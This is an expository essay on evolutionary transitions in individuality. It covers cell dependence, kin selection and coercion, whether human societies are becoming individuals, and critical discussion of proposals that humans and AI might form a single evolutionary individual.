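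In *Social Controls on Cell Survival and Cell Death* (1992), the biologist Martin Raff proposed that most animal cells kill themselves unless other cells keep sending them survival signals. His model was nerve cells, about half of which die in many parts of the developing nervous system. The usual explanation is that they compete for a limited supply of survival signals from the cells they connect to, which leaves about as many nerve cells as the body can use. A cell that strays into the wrong tissue may also die because it doesn't receive the right signals there.

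An army could similarly prevent desertion without guards by giving each soldier a slow poison and handing out the antidote every morning. The soldiers would have good reason to object, because they want to live, whereas a cell doesn't want anything.

Raff and his colleagues later found that this dependence varies between kinds of cell. Cells from the eye's lens and from cartilage can survive in a dish without signals from other kinds of cell, but they still need signals from their own kind.

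### The complexity drain

Body cells have also become simpler than cells that live alone. Human red blood cells, for example, have lost their nucleus. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, illustrates the difference with *Pedinella*, a single-celled organism that drifts in water. It has to feed, move, defend itself and reproduce, and it has two kinds of flagellum (a whip-like thread), tentacles, food vacuoles and many other structures. A skin cell's main job is to stick to other skin cells and shield the body. Blood brings it food, the whole animal moves it around, and germ cells handle reproduction.

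In 2002 McShea tested whether this holds in general. *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity* compares the number of part types in animal and land plant cells with the number in *protists*, single-celled organisms with complex cells. He counted them from published descriptions and electron microscope images.

What counts as a separate part of a cell is not always obvious, so McShea used four definitions, each broader than the last. The strictest included only free-floating parts. The next added parts made of different material from their surroundings, such as the junctions that join cells. The third added parts that stand out by their shape, such as the temporary "foot" that an amoeba extends, and the broadest also included doubtful cases. Besides protists in general, he looked at the closest living single-celled or simply organised relatives of each group. For animals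 these were the choanoflagellates, which live alone or in colonies of similar cells, and for land plants, the chlorophytes, a group of green algae.

The table gives the average number of types of part. The numbers in brackets are the sample sizes.

| Parts included | Animal cells (30) | Land plant cells (18) | Protists (26) | Choanoflagellates (5) | Chlorophytes (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-floating parts only | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1.69 | 0 | 1.40 |
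| Also parts of different material | 1.50 | 2.22 | 3.73 | 2.80 | 3.51 |
| Also parts with a distinct shape | 2.39 | 2.22 | 4.55 | 3.98 | 3.51 |
| Also doubtful cases | 2.77 | 2.44 | 5.54 | 4.60 | 3.90 |

By every definition, animal and plant cells have fewer types of part than protists, and the differences are statistically significant. The comparison with close relatives gives the same result, except that by the strictest definition animal cells have slightly more parts than choanoflagellates, which have none. This exception means little because the sample included only five choanoflagellates.

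On the broadest definition, animal cells appear half as complex as protists. This exaggerates the difference, because McShea counted only the types of parts beyond a standard set, such as mitochondria, which he assumed every cell had unless it was described otherwise. If the standard set contained ten types, for example, the full counts would be 12.77 for animal cells and 15.54 for protists. The counts also leave out any part that the original researchers did not photograph or mention.

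A cell with fewer visible parts may still have the genes for making them. Most cells in an animal carry nearly all of its genes, and a skin cell is simple mainly because it uses only some of them. Mitochondria, however, have lost most of their original genes, which is much harder to reverse.

McShea proposes that natural selection favours economy. A part that no longer does anything useful still takes energy to build and maintain, so wholes whose cells lack it have an advantage. He calls this the only plausible explanation he can think of, but says there is "no positive evidence for it".

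Units can also lose abilities when they are not part of a larger whole that could benefit. McShea discusses the *Black Queen hypothesis*, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2012 to explain why some ocean bacteria cannot make substances they need. Other bacteria make these substances and leak some into the water. A bacterium that stops making its own saves resources and uses what the others leak. Selection on individual bacteria is enough to explain this loss, which leaves them unable to live without their neighbours. Dependence alone is therefore weak evidence that a larger system has subordinated its parts.

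Animal colonies show some evidence of a similar drain. Ant colonies with more castes tend to have smaller workers, and some workers have no ovaries. Bryozoans, tiny sea animals that live in colonies, provide a more direct test. In colonies whose members differ more in form, the average member has fewer types of anatomical part. McShea doubts that anything as drastic has happened to people.

Lineages can reverse integration. Some organisms with many-celled ancestors have gone back to living as single cells, and some animals with colonial ancestors live alone. McShea and Marcot compared moves up to a higher level of organisation with moves back down and found equal numbers of each. The step from bacteria to complex cells looks much harder to undo. But a lineage takes many generations to return to solitary life, and this does not free a liver cell in a living animal.

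### Cancer and the cells that escape

Some of an animal's cells must keep the ability to divide so that the animal can grow and replace worn-out tissue. McShea says this is why bodies remain vulnerable to cancer. A mature red blood cell has no nucleus and can't divide, so it can't become cancerous, but the cells that renew the lining of the gut can because they have to keep dividing.

Cancer usually develops as a line of cells accumulates mutations that weaken the body's control over them. The cells divide without the usual signals and no longer kill themselves when they should. Within the tumour they again evolve as individuals, because they differ from one another and compete, and those that grow faster or survive treatment become more common.

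Cancer cells normally have no long-term future, because a tumour that kills its host dies too. *Transmissible cancers* are the rare exceptions, because their cells pass alive from one animal to another and start new tumours. One spreads among dogs, mainly through mating, and the dog in which it began died thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils pass on another by biting each other, and several more have arisen independently in clams, mussels and related shellfish. Rainey counts these cancers as genuine Darwinian populations, because they persist for many generations, accumulate mutations and undergo natural selection.

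These cells can again reproduce independently and have outlived the bodies they came from, but they can't feed themselves or live outside a host. They have become parasites, much less independent than their single-celled ancestors were.

The cancer kills most of the Tasmanian devils that catch it, and the devils, unlike the cancer cells, can suffer. In this case the body's control over its cells protects the animal, which is the only one involved that has a welfare, so it would be odd to regard the cells' escape from that control as a liberation.

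Cells that exploit a group sometimes end up helping it reproduce. In experiments, Rainey and his colleagues studied mutant microbes that exploited simple groups of other cells. In the right environment, the mutants helped to found new groups and so acted rather like germ cells. Rainey suggests that some multicellular organisms may have acquired their reproductive cells this way.

### The reply from kinship

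A defender of integration can answer that body cells give up almost nothing, because they are nearly clones of one another and the germ cells pass on their genes. On this view, a cell's apparent subordination is its best way of reproducing.

Hamilton's rule has a more general form, which covers any kind of help to any recipient. Selection favours helping when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is the relatedness between them. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes. It equals 1 for clones and ½ for full siblings in most animals. Two strangers have a relatedness of about 0, even though nearly all human DNA is the same.

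Suppose two cells can each help the other, and each time one helps, the helper loses 2 and the recipient gains 3. If both help, each gains 1. But if only its own reproduction counts, each cell does better by not helping. It gets 3 instead of 1 when the other helps, and 0 instead of −2 when the other doesn't. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a two-party version of the free-rider problem.

Hamilton's approach also counts the effect on the other cell, multiplied by *r*. Whatever the other cell does, helping changes the total by 3*r* − 2. Between clones this is 3 − 2 = 1, so selection favours helping and the dilemma disappears. Between siblings it is −½ and between strangers −2, so selection favours not helping.

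The reply explains why cells can give up their own reproduction without being forced. But Birch found a difficulty that remains even when relatedness is high. Bodies and large insect colonies have far more workers than they need. A person who gives blood may lose an eighth of their red blood cells without serious ill effects, so one cell more or less makes no noticeable difference.

To see the problem, let *B* be the benefit if a job gets done, including the benefit to relatives. Let *n* be the number of workers in the group, *g* the fraction of the group already doing the job and *f* the probability that it succeeds, which depends on that fraction. A worker that joins in receives, on average,

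*B* × *f*(*g* + 1/*n*) − *c*,

and a worker that does not join in receives

*B* × *f*(*g*).

If success is worth 1,000 and one more worker raises its probability by one in a million, joining in adds only 0.001 to the expected benefit. A worker that gives up 1 to join in loses more than it gains. High relatedness doesn't help, because *B* already includes everything relatives gain. Birch compares the problem to voting, where one vote almost never decides the result but going to the polls still takes time.

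His solution is coercion. If a worker that holds back suffers a penalty equal to *c*, it saves nothing by doing so, and even a tiny contribution becomes worthwhile. Many insect societies impose such a penalty. In some colonies, the queen and other workers eat around 98% of the eggs that workers lay. Workers there gain little by saving energy for eggs, and few try to lay any. Birch thinks this restraint, which looks voluntary, may have evolved because other insects would eat the eggs anyway.

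On Birch's account, kinship and coercion work together. Kinship favours policing, and policing allows a group to have a great many spare workers. The group can then rely on specialists that are good at only one task, because others can replace any that fail. This would help explain how a body can depend on cells as limited as red blood cells.

Birch suggests that something similar may have happened among body cells, though he says this is speculative. Mutations make a body's cells slightly different from one another, which leaves some room for conflict. Reeve and Jeanne built a model in which each line of cells promotes reproduction by its closest relatives. The slowest-dividing line becomes the germ line because it accumulates the fewest mutations and is therefore the most closely related to all the rest. The other lines then have little chance of reproducing, and programmed cell death might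 have evolved later as a form of self-restraint.

In his review of Bourke, Birch calls this idea extremely tentative. The model assumes that a line of cells exerts more effort the more closely related it is to the line it favours, but it might do better by leaving the effort to other lines that would benefit from the same result. If the model is right, however, the cells controlled one another and didn't need anything like Stewart's ruler to control them.

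The reply from kinship is also about genes rather than welfare. Suppose a man's identical twin forces him to work without pay. As a result, the man has no children instead of the two he would have had, but his work enables his twin to raise five more. He is as closely related to his twin's children as he would have been to his own, so genetically he comes out three children ahead, but he has still been wronged. The reply is strong for a cell, which has no welfare and may have no interest except passing on its genes, but for a creature that can suffer, it leaves out welfare, which matters most.

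### Partners who are not related

The reply does not apply to a partner from another lineage. When *r* is 0, the left side of Hamilton's rule is 0 however large the benefit, so selection never favours a sacrifice that benefits only the other partner.

Kinship still matters within each lineage. The mitochondria in a woman's muscles die with her, but her eggs contain almost identical ones, which she can pass on to her children. Selection can therefore favour mitochondria that sacrifice themselves for other mitochondria. This does not mean that they are compensated for what they give up to the host.

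An unrelated partner has to get something back. Let *v* be the return that helping brings to the helper itself. The condition becomes

*v* + *r* × *b* > *c*,

which reduces to *v* > *c* when *r* is 0. Clones can do without any return, because *r* × *b* may exceed the cost by itself. For unrelated partners, everything depends on *v*.

But *v* can be large simply because the helper has nowhere else to go. Suppose a bacterium living freely leaves five descendants on average. Trapped inside a host, it leaves two if it helps the host and none if it doesn't, because the host then dies. Selection favours helping, even though the bacterium did better outside. Cooperation between unrelated partners can therefore be stable, and satisfy Hamilton's rule, even when one partner would have been better off never meeting the other. The same would be true of people in a union with machines, because they would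 share no descent that could make up for whatever the people lost.

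## The case that human societies do not fit the pattern

The losses described so far happened to cells, bacteria and insects. They are a warning to people only if human societies are the same kind of thing as a body or an ant colony, or are turning into one. McShea, who documented the loss of parts in body cells, doubts that they are.

He counts a group as an individual to the extent that natural selection has acted directly on the group as a whole. Biologists rarely have the data to measure this, so he looks for the conditions that such selection needs and the traces it usually leaves. He thinks human societies have few of either. His argument applies whether people inherit the relevant traits through their genes or learn them from others, because selection can act on both kinds of trait.

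McShea is sceptical about a human transition but does not deny that one has happened. He compares human societies only with transitions that have gone a long way, and leaves aside the possibility that a human one is unfinished. He concludes that either human societies have made little progress towards becoming individuals and will probably not make much more, or they have come a long way by a route so different that the usual signs are missing. Carmel and colleagues overstate his view when they report him as believing that no transition has happened or is under way.

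### Cross-cutting ties

Selection can act on a society only if the society is a distinct thing. McShea counts a set of elements as an entity if they have many connections with each other and fewer with anything outside. A group of friends talking in a corner at a party is an entity of this kind, but it dissolves as they start chatting with the other guests.

It is hard to define any human group so that most of its members' dealings are with each other, because human groups overlap. A person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a school board, all with different members, whereas a liver cell belongs to one liver in one body. Families spread across villages, and trade associations cross national borders. An army has clear ranks, but McShea does not count this as the right kind of hierarchy, because sergeants are not parts of captains as cells are parts of organs.

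He has no measurements to support this, and relies partly on his own experience of groups such as a neighbourhood mailing list that he checks about once a week. He suggests that researchers could map people's interactions and compare them with those between cells in a body. They might find that a nation state is less of an entity than it seems and a family more of one.

The argument also depends on what counts as a society. If the whole world is a single society, ties between countries no longer blur its boundary, because they fall inside it. But a world society has no rivals, as Heylighen and Campbell pointed out, so there can be no selection between societies.

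Overlapping memberships give people some protection that cells lack. Someone who loses a job may still have a family and a church to turn to. This protection is much weaker if the employer, family and church all depend on the same electricity grid and banks.

### Societies seldom reproduce

McShea distinguishes three ways selection can favour one thing over another. In *persistence*, the winner lasts longer, like a single-celled organism that survives a drought by going dormant. In *growth*, the winner gets bigger, like an aspen that spreads across a hillside by sending up new stems. In *reproduction*, the winner leaves more surviving offspring. All three affect every organism, but McShea credits reproduction with producing complex adaptations, because each offspring is a new trial and many trials run at the same time.

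Suppose one offspring in a thousand has a useful new trait. An insect population that produces 10,000 young a year will have ten useful variants every year. At the same rate, if there are 200 states and each founds a new one every 500 years, they will produce one useful variant every 2,500 years.

Societies sometimes reproduce by splitting or by founding colonies, as Western states did around the world. But McShea thinks that most societies have no daughter societies and that the successful ones mainly spread. An empire that conquers its neighbour has grown rather than reproduced.

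In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) considers the most serious objection to treating societies as evolutionary individuals: they do not produce new societies of the same kind. He argues that the theory of transitions in individuality explains how new adaptations arise at a higher level only because the new wholes reproduce in this way. If the requirement is dropped so that societies qualify, the theory no longer explains those adaptations.

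His main opponents are supporters of *cultural group selection*, who hold that groups with cooperative customs outlast or displace other groups. Against them he cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who points out that a community of foragers had few neighbours to compete with and that communities formed and disappeared slowly, yet people adapted to new conditions fairly quickly. People also learn from many members of their community, so a custom often has no single "parent".

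Nejad Kourki allows that societies may still have an interest in growing, and that this may explain some of what they do. This concession is important for the people inside them, because a state that taxes and conscripts its subjects more effectively may conquer its neighbours without reproducing. Governments can also copy another country's police force in a decade, instead of waiting thousands of years for a useful variation to turn up.

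### Changing jobs, keeping organs

Bodies and insect colonies divide reproduction among their members very unequally. McShea uses a model by the palaeontologist Carl Simpson to explain why this matters. If a tenth of a colony's members are defective and a new colony starts from 20 members picked at random, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the new colony starts from one member, the chance is 90%. Colonies therefore do better with a few dedicated reproducers, which also frees the other members to specialise in other tasks. Bryozoan colonies have dedicated reproducers and a division of labour, while coral colonies have no dedicated reproducers and almost no division of labour. Simpson found the same pattern across thousands of colonial and social species.

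Human societies have nothing comparable. Women bear the children, but they can do most other kinds of work throughout their lives, and in many societies men also put considerable effort into raising children. Almost any small group of people that includes both sexes could found a new society.

Human specialisation is also mostly behavioural. Many ants grow into a caste and keep its body for life, and a liver cell never turns into a nerve cell, but a fireman can become a pianist. McShea grants that some jobs suit certain bodies, as horse racing suits small people, and that changing profession gets harder with age. He also grants that flexible specialisation may work better than the permanent kind, and argues only that it differs from what happened in the other transitions.

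There is also little evidence that people have lost parts, as body cells did. McShea knows of no formal data on the question. Human brains probably shrank over the past few thousand years, and some researchers think that humans domesticated themselves, which might have led to the loss of some brain structures. He considers none of this conclusive, and people have surely gained abilities as well. Human anatomy shows no loss comparable to that in the sieve cells of plants, which have hardly any parts left and depend on neighboring cells for what they need. Humans are also physically capable of surviving alone in the wild, which, as far as McShea knows, none of our cells can do.

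This evidence is less reassuring because societies have had little time to change their members. The first cities are less than 6,000 years old, or fewer than 240 human generations at 25 years each. Even if societies were slowly becoming individuals, we would not expect people to have lost organs yet.

### Size, specialisation and inseparability

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, compares the course of human history with that of earlier transitions. He and Ayelet Shavit had previously found that multicellular organisms and insect colonies went through similar changes. Groups grew enormously, their members specialised, and early on they lost the ability to live and reproduce separately. Carmel looked for these changes in human societies over the past 12,000 years.

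He measured *size* by the population of the largest political unit at each time. People once lived in bands of about 25 to 40, several of which made up a tribe. The Mesopotamian city of Uruk had about 40,000 inhabitants at its peak, and Egypt had about 900,000 when a single king united it around 5,100 years ago. The Persian Empire had at least 17 million people 2,500 years ago, and China passed a billion by 1982. The largest unit thus grew ten-million-fold, from hundreds of people to billions.

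*Specialisation* is roughly the number of occupations. Carmel estimates two to four for the Palaeolithic, more than ten for the first city-states, more than 60 for ancient Egypt and several hundred for the Roman Empire. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now lists 5,412.

*Inseparability* means that individuals and small groups cannot survive and reproduce in complete isolation from other societies. Wolves and chimpanzees can often leave their group and found an independent one. Human emigrants usually stay in contact with the society they left, as Greek colonists did. The Polynesians who settled Easter Island are one of the few known exceptions. Carmel considers inseparability nearly complete in every city-state, kingdom and nation since Mesopotamia.

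The rise in size and specialisation is beyond reasonable doubt, although Carmel's method exaggerates how steady it was. He recorded only new highs, so his series could never go down. The evidence for his other criterion, inseparability, is weaker. Carmel says that it can't be quantified for lack of data, and he infers it mainly from specialisation, arguing that no small group of specialists has all the skills a new society needs.

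Carmel's and McShea's claims about whether people can live alone are compatible, because McShea means what a human body can do and Carmel means whether people have the knowledge and companions to found a lasting society. An accountant lost in a forest has the same kind of body as a forager but lacks the forager's skills. Her grandchildren could learn those skills, but a liver cell's descendants could not learn to live in a pond.

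Carmel also found that human societies have no specialist reproducers, even with billions of members, whereas in bodies and insect colonies these are the first specialists and appear in groups of hundreds. He attributes this to the way culture spreads, since a society can become more complex when its members change their behaviour, without anyone having to die out or give up having children. He hypothesises that a transition is under way, at a stage so early that societies still collapse easily.

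He predicts from this hypothesis that society will control its members more closely and meet more of their basic needs. He suggests testing these predictions by, for example, counting new regulations and government ministries. He thinks that people who praise society for protecting its members and people who accuse it of dominating them may be describing the same process. Stewart's farmer, who looks after his animals because he lives off them, both protects and dominates them. But both predictions could come true without any transition, because a richer state can afford more hospitals and inspectors.

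Nejad Kourki accepts that people depend on each other more than ever, and that this may help to explain how large societies form. But he argues that even complete dependence among a society's members would not enable the society to reproduce. A prison whose inmates could not survive outside it, for example, would not produce new prisons as a result.

He is also wary of the prediction about control. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, managed without the top-down control that people associate with complex societies. Carmel, by contrast, thinks the first city-states probably marked a change from egalitarian to coercive societies. Nejad Kourki asks for strong evidence before anyone accepts the prediction, though he does not claim it is false. His concern is that people who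 believe complexity inevitably takes away their freedom may stop defending that freedom, and that rulers can use the belief to excuse injustice.

### Culture as the new individual

In *Did human culture emerge in a cultural Evolutionary Transition in Individuality?*, Davison, Andersson and colleagues propose that humans may have been involved in a transition in which the absorbed units were traditions rather than humans themselves. Traditions are ways of behaving that the young learn from older members of the group.

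Chimpanzees have traditions too, but each works by itself. A community that forgot how to fish for termites could still crack nuts. Early humans who ate large animals needed several traditions that worked together. They had to find suitable stone, make tools from it, obtain a carcass and cut it up, and the tools would have been of little use without a carcass.

Davison and colleagues compare communities to *protocells*, the fatty bubbles that may have enclosed the first genes, to explain how selection could favour whole sets of traditions. A protocell kept its genes together, grew and split in two, and each half received a similar mixture. A chimpanzee community keeps its traditions together because its young learn mostly from other members. When it grows too large, it splits, and each half takes a similar set of traditions. If early human communities did the same, those with a better set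 would have spread. Davison and colleagues hypothesise that, from about 2.5 million years ago, the traditions became parts of a larger cultural individual, which they call a *sociont*.

They tested the idea against seven criteria that biologists use to recognise individuals, including clear boundaries, division of labour and parts that do not work separately. They judged that later human culture meets six of them, early human culture fewer, and chimpanzee culture fewer still. Later human culture fails only the requirement that all parts carry the same information, which they did not expect a union of unlike parts to meet. Much of their evidence is indirect, since stone tools reveal little about how communities split or what they taught their young. Davison and Michod (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, but warned that they were not cultural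 anthropologists and might have misunderstood some of the processes.

Nejad Kourki objects that traditions are the wrong kind of thing to form an individual. Hunting is something a group does, just as running is something a deer does, and a deer's ways of moving are not an organism. If a sociont is a community of people, he finds it unclear which community it would be. Foragers and their ideas moved constantly between bands, and the speakers of a language rarely all acted as a unit.

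Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not imply that people are like cells in a body. Davison and colleagues regard humans as separate individuals in a partnership with their culture, in which neither can survive without the other. They also propose the hypothesis for the small communities of the distant past. They see no reason to think that modern societies are organised the same way and, like Stewart, suggest that competition between groups weakened as societies became larger and fewer.

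### Farming and ultrasociality

In *The economic origins of ultrasociality*, the economists Gowdy and Krall (2015) give a darker account of human societies. They call a species *ultrasocial* if it has a complex division of labour and lives in something like city-states, and they include humans in this group, along with some ants and termites. In an extract from their introduction, which Bownds (2015) published on his blog under the title *Economic origins of ultrasociality*, they describe the spread of farming some 10,000 years ago as a sharp break, after which human societies came to resemble those of insects that produce their own food.

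One view is that farming favoured groups that produced more, and that people's lives often got worse as their groups succeeded. In *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, Krall (2023) argues that growing grain created an "economic superorganism", which expands and makes its members dependent on each other for their material needs. She asks whether human culture is now strong enough to control it.

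In *Ultrasociality without group selection*, the psychologist Krasnow rejects the evolutionary part of this account. People everywhere, including those who have never farmed, can recognise kin, form alliances and spot free riders, so he concludes that much of the psychology behind large societies is older than farming. Peoples who took up farming separately may have developed similar societies because they had similar minds and faced similar conditions, without any selection between groups.

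Krasnow also argues that a worse life is not evidence of group selection, because selection acts on reproduction, not quality of life. People's appetites lead them to eat hamburgers and have heart attacks, and nobody explains that by group selection. Sheskin, Lambert and Baumard (2016) add that many of the harms on Gowdy and Krall's list, such as patriarchy, do not reduce the number of descendants people leave. They think large societies grew by offering individuals a wider choice of cooperation partners.

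Archaeological evidence also counts against the idea that farmers worked for the good of the group. In the reply just before Krasnow's, commentators point out that households in Çatalhöyük, a large early settlement in what is now Turkey, farmed small plots and stored most of their produce privately. The anthropologist Hal Levine notes that people in parts of the Amazon and New Guinea grow crops with little social stratification. He argues that farming was necessary for states but that other causes, such as warfare, were needed to produce them.

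These replies seriously weaken the comparison with ants. They give much less support to the claim that farming left people free or better off, and Krasnow's argument is compatible with the opposite, since people who act on their own motives can still end up with worse lives.

### Dependence without a superorganism

Imagine a valley that can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. Each family takes up farming because it brings in more food, and the population grows to 1,000. If the farmers then find that they work harder and eat worse than their ancestors did, they cannot all go back, because foraging would leave 900 of them without food. The valley's people can no longer do without farming, even though there was no selection between valleys and the valley has no offspring.

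Nejad Kourki accepts that humanity as a whole is in this position, since the Earth could not support billions of foragers. People can therefore become inseparable from a system that is not an evolutionary individual and may never become one. McShea and Nejad Kourki give good reasons to doubt that human beings will end up like body cells, but their arguments do not remove the worry about dependence. If the ten villagers had nowhere else to go, their ruler could take everything beyond what they needed to live and work, whether or not the village counted as an organism.

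## The case that humans and AI could become one individual

McShea and Nejad Kourki doubt that human societies are turning into individuals, largely because societies rarely produce new societies that resemble them. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, agrees about societies made only of people. But he argues that outside conditions can supply the reproduction and inheritance that a group lacks, and that a person with an AI device needs very little such help. He calls transitions that unite people with AI "imminently realizable".

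### How a group can start to evolve

Selection can act on groups only if they have offspring that inherit their differences. Honeybee colonies meet this condition because they produce new colonies that resemble them, but a clump of cells that have just stuck together usually doesn't, because it produces no new clumps.

This makes it hard to explain how clumps came to reproduce. Biologists normally explain a complicated ability by natural selection, but selection among clumps can't begin until clumps have offspring. Sometimes genes that single cells already had can enable clumps to reproduce. In snowflake yeast, whose cells stay attached in branching clusters, genes that control cell death also help a cluster break into smaller ones. In other cases, Rainey sees no such existing mechanism.

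He proposes *ecological scaffolding*, in which outside conditions make groups vary, reproduce and inherit traits before they can do so by themselves. His example is a pond full of single-celled organisms, with a few reeds standing in it. The cells use up most of the oxygen in the water, so they would grow much better at the surface, but they need something to hold on to there. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat. When a mat grows too heavy, it sinks and dies, and a cell that drifts over from another mat can start a new one on the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its founder came from. The mats therefore vary, reproduce and inherit traits, although the cells have no special ability to form a larger organism.

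Selection among mats can then work against selection among cells. Within a mat, fast-dividing cells outgrow slower ones. But if slower cells make more glue and their mats last longer, those mats have more time to send out founders. Eventually the mats may evolve their own ways of doing what the pond first did for them. In experiments with bacteria, Rainey and his colleagues have seen groups evolve a life cycle that alternates between mat-forming cells and dispersing cells.

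### The red and green bacteria

The pond example unites relatives, but Rainey also describes an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell to show that scaffolding can hold different partners together. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in a fluorescent protein, which made one strain glow red and the other green. An equal mixture looks yellow.

Rogers and McConnell put equal mixtures into 60 small wells on a plastic plate. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used each sample to start a community in a fresh well. The other 30 communities died out. In one version they chose the communities closest to yellow, and in the control they chose at random. Both versions ran for 35 cycles, or 70 days.

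The green strain grew faster and took over completely in the control. When the experimenters selected for yellow, the communities were still yellow at the end.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the ratio of red to green cells falls by a fifth in every cycle. After 35 cycles, an equal mixture would contain about one red cell for every 2,500 green ones, and a sample of 100 would usually contain no red cells. But sampling is random, so a sample of 100 cells from an equal mixture often contains 45 or 55 red cells. Some new communities therefore start with a higher proportion of red cells than their parent had, and choosing the yellowest communities preserves them.

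Selection on whole communities thus overcame the advantage of the green cells, but only because the experimenters kept choosing among them. Rainey predicts that the partners would eventually evolve interactions that kept the mixture stable. Suppose only one in ten new communities closely resembles its parent, and a mutant red cell then appears whose interaction with green cells raises the proportion to one in two. Its communities would leave five times as many close copies and soon replace the rest. The experiment did not demonstrate this step, and the evidence for it is a mathematical model by Rainey and others, in which such interactions evolve and offspring keep resembling their parents even after the outside selection stops.

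### Passing on the device

People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. AI devices also vary, because each learns from its user, but they don't have offspring. Under Rainey's proposed solution, every child gets a new device loaded with a copy of the contents of the parents' AI device. The person and the AI then form a pair, and their offspring pair inherits something from both partners. This doesn't require adding anything to human eggs or sperm.

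Parents already pass on old phones with their apps and information, and Rainey imagines a law requiring them to copy this content for their children. He suggests this would probably work best if the content came from only one parent, as mitochondria do. If both parents passed on mitochondria, the two sets could compete inside the child and harm it.

One could object that the same argument applies to a hammer, since people inherit tools and tools affect survival. Rainey accepts the similarity but points out that AI can learn from its user and respond at once, so the two can come to depend on each other much faster. He notes that phone apps already influence people's health, travel and choice of partner.

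The copying rule does seem to be enough for selection to begin, but selection may not accomplish much. Suppose that children inherit an AI assistant from their mother. Women with the common kind have 2 children on average, and women with a rarer kind have 2.2 because it nudges them to marry earlier. If the rarer kind starts with 1% of users, it needs about 48 generations to reach half of them, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. It would spread just as fast if earlier marriage made its users miserable, because its spread depends only on how many children they have.

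Rainey allows for rapid changes in devices and operating systems, and requires only that what the AI has learned from its users passes to their children. But this information would have to survive many centuries of new software and still affect how many children people have. A company could wipe out the inherited differences at once by updating every assistant in the same way. People may well come to depend on AI within a generation, but through habit and convenience, as the farmers in the valley came to depend on farming, and hardly through the slow selection Rainey describes.

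### Two human futures

Rainey also considers what it would take for groups of people to evolve as units. A government or religion could assign everyone to a group, allow people to have children only within it, and forbid them to move. A group that reached some target, such as a certain size, would have to split in two, and the halves would replace a group that had failed. Selection would then act on the groups much as it acted on the wells of bacteria.

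Rainey sees almost no chance that such groups would carry on without enforcement. Their members would differ genetically and lose something by following the rules, so they would have something to gain by breaking them. Only the evolution of sterile workers could change this. A single line of people, the equivalent of a queen bee, would have all the children, and everyone else would serve them. The members would be close relatives, and selection among groups would de-Darwinize them, as it did the cells of the body. Rainey considers this "an infinitely remote possibility" and says it would be "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people today.

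In the same article, he uses milder language about the union with AI, worrying mainly that political or religious groups could impose algorithms that serve their own interests. But in an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) says that people today would probably be horrified by this future too. He expects both partners to lose the right to reproduce independently, and fears that humans will be the subordinate partner. So the main difference he sees between the two futures is how likely they are.

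His reasons for thinking the union more likely are good, at least for its early stages. A parent gives up almost nothing by copying a device, whereas giving up children is a great sacrifice. Households can also adopt AI one at a time, without anyone reorganising society.

The difference shrinks once people depend on the AI. Rainey expects dependence to make enforcement unnecessary. If a parliament repealed a copying law in its first year, people would carry on much as before. But if it later became impossible to find work or get medical treatment without an inherited assistant, people would keep copying their devices after a repeal, even if they hated the arrangement. An easy start makes this future more likely without making its later stages less oppressive.

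People would still lose less than in a society with sterile workers. They could have children, though only together with the AI, much as a mitochondrion can divide only inside a cell. They would lose the ability to leave and perhaps much of their self-direction. Most people would surely prefer this to being a sterile worker, but that is a low standard. Rainey thinks that members of the union would barely know that humans had ever been independent, so their lack of complaint would be weak evidence that they were well off.

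### Less autonomy, more stability

In September 2025, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg published an opinion piece in *PNAS* that moved the argument from personal devices to society. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in Bownds (2025), *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describe a worldwide AI that persists without reproducing, learns from people and shapes what they do. It might arise through economic competition without anyone planning it, and it would probably rewrite some of its own code in response to feedback.

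According to excerpts that the forum user C C (2025) posted under the same title, the AI would be an "informational center" that coordinates people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while humans would provide reproduction, energy and bodies. Rainey and Hochberg compare the AI to the nucleus, which contains most of a cell's genes, so humans correspond to the mitochondrion. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because people built AI, whereas the ancestors of the nucleus and the mitochondrion were separate organisms. It is also odd that humans would provide reproduction, since the nucleus largely controls it in a cell.

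They concede that the prospect may look dystopian, but argue that in evolutionary terms it may be "neither anomalous nor necessarily undesirable". In *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release about the article, Hochberg says that many great transitions involved "a loss of autonomy" but led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation".

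Biologists would mostly agree with Hochberg's statement about the past, but it gives people little reason to welcome such a change. The whole becomes more complex, but McShea found that its parts tend to become simpler. Stability is good for the members only if the organisation treats them tolerably well. A dictatorship that lasts for centuries may be far worse for its subjects than one that soon gives way to something better. Being normal in evolution doesn't make such changes desirable either, since extinction is also normal.

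A single worldwide AI also creates a problem for the theory, because a composite of all humanity would have no offspring and, like a single world society, no rivals. Bownds takes the article to mean that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI. These combinations would have rivals, but they would still need to reproduce.

### Three routes

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey addresses this difficulty by distinguishing three ways humans and AI might combine. He calls a transition *autogenic* if one of the partners began as a product of the other's lineage. He warns that people may miss such a transition because they still think of the product as a tool.

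In Rainey's first route, a worldwide AI persists without reproducing and keeps improvements because companies retrain and update it. Rainey now says that this falls short of a full transition because the composite of humans and AI has no offspring either, though it would come closer if institutions allowed people to reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI. Under the division of labour he proposed with Hochberg, humans on this route would be in the mitochondrion's position, but unlike mitochondria they would keep their genes and remain the only part that reproduced.

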